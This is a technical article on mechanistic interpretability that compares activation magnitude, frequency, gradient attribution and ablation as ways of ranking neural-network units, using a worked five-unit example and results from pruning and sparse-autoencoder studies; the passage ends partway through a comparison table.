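# Activation magnitude and the causal importance of units in neural networks

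## Units, activations and four ways to rank them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing very many intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability studies those numbers, and the weights used to compute them, to find out how a network produces its behaviour. Researchers often start with a concept, such as dogs, or a behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, and look for the parts of the network responsible for it. Nobody can examine every part of a large network by hand, so they rank the parts by some score and look closely at the top of the list. The simplest score is how strongly each part responds. For dogs, researchers would give the network a lot of text about dogs and see which parts produce the largest numbers.

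But a part can respond very strongly to dogs while the rest of the network barely uses that response. Researchers therefore also use scores that take the network's output into account, and these often disagree with the simple score and with each other. Once a few terms are defined, the arithmetic in a six-row table can explain most of the disagreement.

A unit is any single part of a network that a researcher can measure and change. Its activation is its numerical value for a given input, and the magnitude of the activation is the absolute value of that number.

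### Neurons, feature maps and the residual stream

The most familiar unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Usage of the term "neuron" varies. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for one dimension of the output of any network component, and note that other writers call the same thing a feature, an expert or a unit.

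In image networks, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the picture and gives one activation at each position. The resulting grid is a feature map. The same weights produce every activation in the map, so it makes sense to treat the whole map as one unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) did this for the image classifier Inception in *How Important Is a Neuron?* and had 5,484 filters to rank.

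Modern language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP block, which works on each position separately and contains the neurons. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there:

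new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. An MLP neuron therefore adds a fixed vector, its output weights, multiplied by its activation. That addition stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

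The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers looking for concepts in the stream therefore tend to look for directions, which may involve many coordinates.

After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

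probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

The training loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. For a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient of an output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes for tiny changes in the unit's activation. A gradient of 3 means that raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every unit at once, which saves a lot of computation.

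### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons make awkward units because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction for each concept, with the directions overlapping slightly.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to undo this. Researchers freeze the language model, collect its internal vectors at one place, and train the SAE to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For a residual-stream vector x it computes

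z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, its decoder direction, and when the latent is active it adds that direction, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, put the usual size of the dictionary at 16 to 128 times the width of the stream, so a model with 2,000 numbers per token would get somewhere between 32,000 and 256,000 latents. Only a small fraction are active on any one token.

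Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which in the standard version is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if the decoder directions could have any length, the SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking all its activations and stretching the directions to compensate. Researchers typically prevent this by fixing each direction's length at one, which makes a latent's activation equal the length of the vector it contributes. The penalty still lowers activations, so a latent's activation may be low even where its concept is plainly present. Later designs fix this in various ways, such as keeping only the k largest activations and dropping the penalty.

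Many sources call latents "features". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that definition, an SAE latent that tracks dogs perfectly but has no effect on the rest of the model isn't a feature. "Latent" is the safer word because it doesn't assume the causal relevance that needs to be tested.

### Causal importance depends on three choices

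The causal importance of a unit is how much a stated output metric changes, on stated inputs, when someone changes the unit in a stated way. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as a difference between two runs:

effect = F(unit set to a new value) − F(unit left as it was)

Here F is the output metric, a single number chosen by the researcher, such as the loss, the probability of an answer, or the rate at which a model refuses requests. The choice of metric can change a unit's measured effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone. The right continuation is "Mary". If a unit raises the logits of both names by the same amount, it has no effect on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". But it increases the log probability of "Mary", because words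 that aren't names become less probable. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

A unit's importance also depends on the inputs used to test it. Some tests compare two prompts, and a unit can matter a great deal for one pair and not at all for another. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and replace a unit's activation with the one saved from a run on a second prompt. If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", the test identifies units that carry the identity of the landmark. If it is the Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the test identifies units that carry the language of the text.

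There are several ways to intervene on a unit. Ablation removes its contribution by setting its activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over some dataset (mean ablation), and the two can give different results. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another input, as in the Colosseum example. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, often a decoder direction, to the model's internal state to push the output one way. One of these interventions may change the output when another does not.

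So the bare statement that a neuron "is important" leaves out most of what anyone would need in order to check it.

### The four scores

Activation magnitude ranks a unit by the size of its activation, usually the average or maximum over a chosen set of inputs. Frequency ranks it by the fraction of inputs on which it is active. For SAE latents, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses the fraction of tokens on which the activation is positive. Gradient attribution gives a linear estimate of an intervention's effect without running the intervention. It multiplies the change the intervention would make to the activation by the gradient of the output metric. Intervention effect is the measured change in the output metric after ablating, patching or steering the unit.

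Magnitude and frequency are computed without reference to the output, so they can't show by themselves whether the output depends on a unit. They take little compute, since a single run over the data gives both for every unit. Zhang and colleagues group the two together as a first-pass screen, but they are worth separating because a unit that is faintly active on every token outranks one that is intensely active on a few tokens by frequency but not by magnitude. In SAEs, a latent's frequency can understate how often its concept occurs. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction.

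Gradient attribution adds one backward pass per input. Measured interventions take the most compute because each unit normally requires its own run of the model. Testing 16,000 latents one by one takes 16,000 forward passes for every input.

When the intervention sets a unit to zero, the change in activation is minus the original value. Gradient attribution then becomes gradient times activation, and its sign indicates whether removing the unit should lower or raise the output.

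### A network worked by hand

Suppose the last step of a network computes one logit, y, from five units:

y = 0.1a + 3b + 2·min(1, e) + 4·min(1, c + d)

The expression min(1, e) is the smaller of 1 and e, so that term stops growing once e reaches 1. On one input, the activations are a = 10, b = 1, e = 3 and c = d = 1. The four terms come to 1, 3, 2 and 4, and y = 10. The output metric is y and the intervention is zero ablation. In real networks, removing a unit changes the activations of the units it feeds into. Here all five units feed the output in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

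| Unit | Activation | Gradient of y | Gradient × activation | Fall in y when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| c and d together | – | – | 0 | 4 |

Frequency has no column because a single input can't show how often a unit is active. Magnitude ranks unit a first by a wide margin, then e, with b, c and d tied for third. Gradient times activation ranks b first and a second, and the other three units score zero. Single ablation ranks b first, e second and a third, and c and d score zero.

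Unit a ranks first by magnitude because its activation is large, but it has little effect because its outgoing weight is small. For ordinary ReLU neurons, the size of the activation is partly arbitrary. If we divide the weights and the constant that feed a by ten and multiply its outgoing weight by ten, the network computes the same output on every input, but a now has an activation of 1 and a weight of 1. It drops from first place to a tie for second in the magnitude ranking, while its gradient times activation and its ablation effect are both still 1. Holding decoder directions to length one prevents this rescaling for SAE latents, but a latent with a large activation may still have little effect, because later layers may barely respond to the direction in which it writes. They may also cancel it, which is the example Zhang and colleagues give when they warn that high activation "does not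 guarantee causal necessity". Magnitude also doesn't show the sign of a unit's effect. As Dhamdhere and colleagues observe, a ReLU's activation is positive whether the unit pushes the prediction up or down. If the weight on a were −0.1, a would still rank first, and removing it would raise y.

Unit e is saturated, meaning that small changes to it don't affect the output but a large change would. At e = 3, the term 2·min(1, e) is flat, so the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the activation. Yet setting e to zero lowers the output by 2. The example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), equivalent to min(1, x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue that measuring how much a cause contributed requires a baseline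 that specifies what its absence would look like. Ablation includes such a baseline, whereas a gradient measures only the effect of small changes around the current value.

The size of the change matters here as much as its direction. Cutting e from 3 to 1.5 does nothing, cutting it to 0.5 lowers the output by 1, and only cutting it to zero lowers the output by the full 2. Raising e also does nothing, so a researcher who only steered e upwards would conclude, correctly for that intervention, that e has no effect.

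Units c and d are redundant. Either one alone is enough to fill the last term, so removing just one leaves y unchanged, and ablation gives both a score of zero. The gradient is also zero for both, because c + d = 2 is past the point where the term goes flat. Removing both lowers y by 4, more than removing any single unit in the network does. The single removals in the table therefore account for only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of the 10 points of y, and the other 4 come from the pair. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a small network with the same structure, in which two inputs are both at 1 and setting either to 0 changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the term *overdetermination* for such cases, in which several similar causes are at work at once, and argues that interventions systematically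 miss them.

The obvious remedy is to remove units in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Five units make ten pairs, while 16,000 latents make about 128 million pairs and even more groups of three or four. Sajjad and colleagues note that an exact search over all combinations is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of units grows.

Another option is to run the test in reverse, starting with all five units at zero, so that y = 0, and restoring one at a time to its original value. Restoring b gives y = 3, e gives 2, a gives 1, and c and d each give 4. Units c and d, which tied for last place before, now tie for first, although the network, metric and activations are the same. In patching experiments, Heimersheim and Nanda call the restoring direction denoising and the breaking direction noising. They compare a pair like c and d to an OR gate, where either input is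 enough. Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, and noising finds neither. The reverse is true for an AND gate, where the output needs both inputs. Restoring tests whether a unit is sufficient to bring the output back, while breaking tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Neither direction is correct in general.

A different input can separate the pair without any new intervention. If d is inactive on another example while c stays at 1, removing c there lowers y by the full 4. The choice of metric can also reorder the table. Suppose the model gives a certain answer only when y is above 7.5, and the researcher records only whether it gives that answer. Removing b lowers y to 7, so the model no longer gives the answer. Removing e lowers y to 8 and removing a lowers it to 9, so in both cases the model still gives the answer. On this metric, b is the only unit whose single removal has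 any effect, and e scores the same as c even though removing e lowers y by 2.

### Units that are rarely active

The table covers one input, but most published rankings average over many, which introduces another source of disagreement. If the weights stay the same, suppose a is at 10 on every input, while b is at 1 on one input in a hundred and at zero on the rest. When b is active, removing it has an effect of 3, against 1 for removing a. Averaged over all hundred inputs, the effect of removing b is 0.03, against 1 for a, so the ranking reverses even though both units work the same way as before.

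With zero ablation the relation is exact in a network like this one, because there is nothing to remove when a unit is already at zero:

average effect over all inputs = frequency × average effect where the unit is active

A researcher who wants to shrink a model without hurting its general accuracy probably wants the left-hand side. One who is looking for the unit behind a rare behaviour wants the last factor on the right, and has to find inputs that activate the unit before measuring anything. Such a unit can also be dropped from the list at the start because it is rarely active. Barez and colleagues mention an activation rate of 0.01 per cent as a possible cut-off below which a latent counts as dead, meaning it wastes space in the dictionary, though they add that the threshold should vary with the setting. If b were active on one token in 20,000, it would fall below that cut-off but would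 still move y by 3 each time it fired.

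## The case for ranking by activation strength and frequency

In the five-unit network, unit a ranked first by activation magnitude, although removing it mattered less than removing b or e. Someone who ranks units by activation can fairly reply that the weights in that example are invented, whereas real weights come from training. Training changes the weights that feed a unit in whatever way lowers the loss. If a unit responds strongly and reliably to dogs, it probably came to do so because later layers used the response.

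The same argument can be used to find unimportant units. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) reason that ReLU sets many activations to zero, which lets feature maps work as detectors. A map with small activations is therefore probably unimportant for the task. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) argue that a neuron whose output is nearly always zero adds almost nothing to the sums in the next layer.

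Activation scores are also quick to compute because they need only forward passes. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) scored more than 400,000 SAE latents in the language model Gemma-2 2B. This took 555 seconds on one graphics card, including loading the model and testing the result on 4,000 questions. Magnitude and frequency need no output metric, which helps with a concept like dogs, where it isn't obvious which output to measure.

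### From activations to a ranking

To find out what a single unit responds to, researchers usually look at its top-activating examples. They run the network over a large collection of inputs, record the unit's activation on each, and read the inputs with the highest activations. Sajjad and colleagues describe an early version by Kádár and colleagues, who took the 20 five-word contexts with the highest activations for each neuron and named the concept by hand. More recent tools use another model to name the concept.

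The simplest way to rank units for a given concept is to collect inputs that contain the concept, average each unit's activation over them and sort the units by the average. *SALVE* (2025) selects the main SAE latents for an image class this way, then steers against their decoder directions to suppress the class.

A unit that is active on everything will have a high average on dogs too, so many researchers subtract its average on inputs without the concept. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, use a version that first divides each latent's average by the total over all latents:

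score = (latent's mean with concept / sum of all means with concept) − (latent's mean without / sum of all means without)

Suppose both sums are 100. A latent that averages 8 on pictures with horses and 7 on pictures without them scores 0.01. A latent that averages 3 with horses and 0 without scores 0.03, so it ranks higher even though its activations are smaller.

Correlation is closely related to this contrast. If each input has a yes-or-no label, such as whether the model answered correctly, the correlation between the label and a unit's activation is

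r = (m₁ − m₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the unit's mean activations on the "yes" and "no" inputs, p is the share of "yes" inputs, and s is the standard deviation of the activation. For a fixed set of labels, ranking by correlation therefore means ranking by the contrast divided by how much the unit varies. A small but steady difference can beat a large erratic one.

To measure frequency, Hu and colleagues defined the average percentage of zeros (APoZ) for feature maps:

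APoZ = number of zero activations / (number of images × positions in the map)

A high APoZ means the map is rarely active. APoZ was computed over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Research on multilingual models often uses a more elaborate count called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to both neurons and SAE latents. For each language k, researchers measure the fraction of text, p_k, on which the unit is active. They divide these fractions by their sum to get shares q_k, and compute

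LAPE = −sum of q_k · log q_k over all languages

A unit that is active only on French has a LAPE of 0. One that is equally active on four languages has a LAPE of log 4, about 1.39. The units with the lowest LAPE become candidates for "language-specific" units.

### What frequency adds, and where it misleads

Rescaling the weights of unit a changed its place in the magnitude ranking, but it would not change how often the unit is active, because a positive number divided by ten is still positive. Ranking by frequency also prevents a unit from reaching the top of the list because of a few extreme values.

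A unit that is active on every input gets a perfect frequency score whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used a simple frequency rule as its baseline, selecting every neuron whose activation stayed above zero throughout all the sentences in a language. The rule selected a relatively large number of neurons, some of them shared between languages. LAPE addresses this by comparing how often a neuron is active in different languages.

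That comparison creates the opposite problem, because a neuron that is active on only three words in the whole collection, all of them French, has a LAPE of 0, the best possible score. To exclude such neurons, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) requires a neuron's frequency in at least one language to reach the 95th percentile of all measured frequencies. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), the cut-off was 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the text in some language to count. A neuron for French negation, if there is one, would fail that test however much the model depended on it.

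Averages can understate rare units in another way. Suppose a latent is active on one prompt in a hundred, with activation 1, and the output has a gradient of 3 with respect to it on that prompt and 0 on the others. Its average activation is 0.01 and its average gradient is 0.03, so their product is 0.0003. The average of the products, which is what gradient attribution estimates, is 0.03, a hundred times as large. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) separates these two quantities for ablations of SAE latents and finds that, for a substantial share of the latents examined, the product of averages misses more than it captures.

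"Active" also needs a definition. With ReLU, zero is a natural boundary, but many current language models use smooth activation functions whose outputs are rarely exactly zero and often slightly negative. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) warns that LAPE is sensitive to how "active" is defined.

### Removing units that are rarely active

Hu and colleagues tested their argument on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They found 631 neurons that output zero more than 90 per cent of the time. In the last convolutional layer, neurons output zero 93 per cent of the time on average.

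They worked mainly on that layer and the first fully connected one. They removed the neurons whose APoZ was well above the layer's average, retrained the network from the surviving weights, and repeated the process. After six rounds they had cut the feature maps in the convolutional layer from 512 to 390 and the neurons in the fully connected layer from 4,096 to 1,513. The network had fewer than half its original parameters, and its top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its five best guesses) had risen from 88.4 to 89.8 per cent.

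Retraining makes this result hard to interpret. When Hu and colleagues trimmed four groups of layers at once, top-5 accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 89.6. So a network can recover from losing units it was using. Molchanov and colleagues saw something similar when they randomly removed feature maps from AlexNet, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, with some retraining after each removal. The network ended up at most 4 percentage points less accurate than one pruned to the same amount of computation with a gradient criterion. Accuracy before retraining is better evidence of how much the removed units mattered. In the first round on VGG-16, Hu and colleagues removed 24 maps and 619 neurons, and top-5 accuracy fell from 88.4 to 85.9 per cent. This supports the claim that rarely active neurons tend to matter little, at least in those two layers and for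 overall accuracy.

### Cheap scores against measured removal

For a more direct comparison, Molchanov and colleagues took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on about 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species, until it classified 72.2 per cent of test images correctly. They then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn, recorded the absolute change in the loss, and put the map back. Ranking the maps by this change gave them a reference unaffected by retraining.

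They compared this ranking with several that take less compute, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The gradient criterion is the absolute value of gradient times activation. The figures below are for rankings within each layer and include other networks and datasets.

| Network and data | Size of weights | Mean activation | Frequency (APoZ) | Gradient criterion |
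|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.58 |

In the first four rows, mean activation is a fairly good guide, better than frequency but worse than the gradient criterion. In the last row it is nearly useless, and frequency is no better. Architecture can't explain the difference, because the two rows above also use AlexNet.

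The difference probably comes from the task. AlexNet learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object before its further training on birds or flowers. Some of its feature maps respond to things like wheels or text, which rarely appear in photographs of birds. Those maps have small activations and contribute little, so a ranking by activation correctly puts them at the bottom. On ImageNet, nearly every map is useful for some class, and a map with a low average activation may be essential for a few classes. The results for weights fit this explanation. The weights were learned mostly on ImageNet, and their size predicts importance fairly well there (0.57) but poorly after the change of task (0.17 and 0.36). Molchanov and colleagues used only 5,000 images for the ImageNet reference ranking, which may have made it noisy, but noise alone wouldn't leave the weights at 0.57 while mean activation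 fell to 0.09.

How well activation predicts importance also depends on the layer's depth. In the last convolutional layer of the bird network, mean activation and the gradient criterion each had a correlation of 0.77 with the reference ranking, and frequency had 0.65. In the sixth layer, the correlation was 0.41 for mean activation and 0.16 for frequency. Hu and colleagues concentrated on the last convolutional layer and one other, so they tested their method close to where it works best. Comparing raw activations between layers adds further error because their typical size changes with depth. Over the whole bird network, mean activation had a correlation of only 0.35, which rose to 0.64 once Molchanov and colleagues had rescaled the scores within each layer. Rescaling helped the gradient criterion even more, raising its correlation from 0.14 to 0.73.

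Activation was most useful for identifying the lowest-ranked feature maps. Among the tenth with the lowest gradient-criterion scores, low scores were much more closely associated with low activations than with small gradients. Small activations are therefore better evidence that a unit is unimportant than large activations are that it is important. Adding mean activation to the gradient criterion barely improved its agreement with the reference ranking. Researchers still combine the two. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), for example, ranks neurons by a weighted mix of activation and gradient.

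These are old results on image classifiers, and the test is not simple to repeat on the neurons of a language model. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by the effect of removing each one, once on each half of a dataset. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.059 in one setting and −0.366 in another. If the removal ranking is this inconsistent, a low correlation between it and activation magnitude is not evidence against activation magnitude.

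Removing a whole group of units has a larger effect, which is easier to measure. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared two small language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2, and found that 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 MLP neurons had a counterpart in GPT-2. Setting these to zero damaged Pythia's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reported a similar result in an image network. It silenced units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, and found a correlation of −0.61 between the units' activations and the effect on recognition, meaning that stronger activations went with larger losses.

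*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers identified neurons that seemed to represent grammatical roles, such as who did something or when it happened. They removed the neurons for one role at a time, trained the model on a role-labelling task, and measured its score for that role. Removing the "time" neurons lowered the score by 2.4 to 4.9 per cent, while removing the "location" and "manner" neurons had almost no effect. Removing the "agent" neurons lowered the scores of the two smaller models but raised those of the two larger ones, by 1.9 and 14.4 per cent.

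### Strong activations and moderate ones

All of these rankings compare one unit with another. Using top-activating examples also assumes that most of a unit's effect on the network's output occurs on the inputs where its activation is highest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. They set each channel (feature map) to zero in turn and measured the change in loss and accuracy on each of 50,000 validation images. Then they sorted the images by the channel's activation and added up the absolute effects, starting with the highest activation.

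| Images with the highest activation | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 10 per cent of images by activation account for 31 per cent of the effect, compared with the 10 per cent expected if activation made no difference. The top 15 images have more than eight times the effect of an average image. Stronger activation therefore goes with a larger effect, as holders of this view would expect. But those 15 images are so few that they contribute only a tiny part of the total effect. The images between the top 10 per cent and the middle of the list contribute 46 per cent, more than the top 10 per cent.

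This complicates popular ways of describing units. According to Oikarinen and Weng, the automatic tool MILAN bases its descriptions on the top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Relying on top images does no harm when moderate activations represent the same concept as strong ones, which is sometimes the case. *Curve Detectors*, a study of a family of units in the image classifier InceptionV1, examined images at different levels of activation and found that weak activations came from edges and angles. The researchers regard this as a natural extension of detecting curves, and they conclude that any second function would have to be rare. But Oikarinen and Weng found a channel in ResNet-50 that activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dogs and similar animals, so anyone searching for dog units by top-activating examples would miss it.

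### Selection by activation in 2025 and 2026

Ranking by activation is still common for SAE latents. Guo and colleagues describe the usual practice as ranking latents by correlations, differences in class averages or statistical tests on each latent, and then steering or ablating the top-ranked ones.

CorrSteer is a good example because Cho and colleagues separate selection from testing. They run the model on a benchmark and record each latent's activation while the model writes its answer, taking the maximum when the answer has several tokens. They correlate these activations with whether the answer was right or, on a safety benchmark, whether the model refused, and pick the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer. They then steer with each chosen latent at its average activation on the successful answers. In one variant, they also test the chosen latents and drop any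 that don't improve the result.

On Gemma-2 2B, steering with one latent per layer raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent. The refusal rate on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection rose from 46.6 to 73.8 per cent, although with only 108 requests it varied a lot between runs. Cho and colleagues also adapted a rival method that selects latents with gradient information, which takes more computation. It reached 52.8 per cent on MMLU and didn't increase refusals.

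Despite these gains, average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths word problems, dropped from 54.4 to 40.3 per cent. In one run at the standard steering strength, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points, but refusals of safe requests also rose, from 2.4 to 21.9 per cent.

Cho and colleagues include a control that steers with randomly chosen latents, which lowered MMLU accuracy to 6.3 per cent. They take this as proof that the correlation step is essential, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so steering with random latents evidently stopped the model from giving usable answers. Avoiding that failure shows little about how well correlation selects latents. The variant that tests the latents proposed by correlation is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B, with one latent proposed for each of 31 layers, 27 passed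 the test for HarmBench, 24 for MMLU, and only 5 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Cassano and colleagues had less success with direct intervention. They used a contrast score to find latents in an image generator that reliably detect objects such as horses, but suppressing those latents enough to remove the object visibly damaged the image. They got better results by using the latents only to locate the object, then overwriting those patches of the model's internal state with patches from elsewhere in the same image.

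Guo and colleagues compared the selection rules on four language models. For each task, they used each rule to choose up to ten latents, ablated those latents together and measured the effect on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation for every combination of model and task, and larger effects than sets chosen by class averages for most combinations. Guo and colleagues still recommend activation-based scores for finding candidates.

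## The case for gradient attribution

Gradient attribution usually did best in the tests by Guo and colleagues, which is unsurprising because those tests measured the effect of ablation and gradient attribution estimates that effect. The case for it therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is and how much computation it saves.

### Deriving the score

Let F(a) be the output metric when a unit has activation a on some input. An intervention changes the activation to a′. If F is smooth, its Taylor expansion around a is

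F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a)·g + ½(a′ − a)²·h + …

where g is the gradient of F with respect to the unit and h is the rate at which that gradient changes. Gradient attribution keeps the first term and drops the rest. For the three commonest interventions, this gives

zero ablation: effect ≈ −a·g

mean ablation: effect ≈ −(a − ā)·g, where ā is the unit's average activation

patching: effect ≈ (activation on the other input − a)·g

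In the first line, the estimated effect is the product of the activation and the gradient, so a ranking by magnitude omits the gradient. Rankings by magnitude and by estimated effect agree if all the gradients are the same size, and they diverge as the gradients vary more in size. In the five-unit network, the gradients ranged from 0 to 3.

Under mean ablation, a unit with a large activation can have an estimated effect of zero. In the earlier example, a is always at 10 and b is at 1 on only one input in a hundred. On an input where b is active, zero ablation gives an estimated fall in y of 1 for a and 3 for b. Mean ablation gives 0 for a, because its average is also 10, and 2.97 for b. Researchers can use zero ablation to study what the output depends on, and mean ablation to study what is special about a particular input.

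Researchers can get the gradient for every latent in an SAE from a single gradient, taken with respect to the residual-stream vector. The dot product of that gradient with a latent's decoder direction is the gradient for that latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, so testing each one would take 2 million forward passes. For neurons, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradient attribution can estimate the effect of patching each one with two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

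Gradient attribution comes from pruning. Around 1990, *Optimal Brain Damage* used a Taylor expansion to estimate how much deleting a single weight would raise the loss. It relied on the second-order term because training pushes the average gradient of the loss towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues used the size of the first-order term as their gradient criterion for feature maps. In 2022 Neel Nanda proposed the same first-order approximation for activation patching in language models and called it attribution patching. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) extended it to SAE latents and the connections between them.

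### Units that could change the output and units that did

Some researchers rank units by the gradient alone, which measures how sensitive the output is to a unit rather than how much the unit contributed. When b is zero on an input, the gradient of y with respect to b is still 3, because raising b would raise y. But b contributed nothing to y on that input, and its attribution for zero ablation is 0.

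Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain the distinction using text that a model has written. The gradient identifies latents that could have made the text more probable, whether or not they were active, while attribution identifies the active latents that did make it more probable. They recommend the gradient for choosing which latents to steer with and attribution for working out why the model wrote what it did, and they use attribution this way in their own work on misaligned behaviour. They also suggest computing attribution on text that the model itself produced, because its activations may contain little that would have caused text written by someone else.

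An inactive unit can get a nonzero score only if the baseline is nonzero. Mean ablation would raise b from zero to its average of 0.01, which would increase y by an estimated 0.03, a trivial amount. But if a latent for refusal is usually active on dangerous requests and stays at zero on one that the model answers, its inactivity may explain why the model answered. Mean ablation can detect this because it raises the latent to its average, whereas zero ablation leaves it unchanged.

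### Averaging the gradient along a path

The estimate goes wrong when the gradient changes between a and a′, as it does for the saturated unit e. Taking the gradient at the other end of the range, e = 0, gives 2 × 3 = 6, which is three times the true effect.

Gradient times activation also overestimates the effect of a unit that has just crossed a threshold. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(y − 1, 0). They place y just below 1, where the gradient is actually zero, but the example works just above 1. At y = 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the output.

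Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for inputs such as pixels, deals with both errors. It moves from a baseline x′ to the actual input x in a straight line and averages the gradient on the way:

score of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

The same calculation works for units if all five activations in the small network grow together from zero to their actual values. Unit e goes from 0 to 3, and its gradient is 2 for the first third and 0 after that. The average gradient is 2/3, so the attribution for e is 2/3 × 3 = 2, which is correct. The sum c + d reaches 1 halfway, so the gradients for c and d are each 4 in the first half and 0 in the second, an average of 2.

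| Unit | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Fall in y when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
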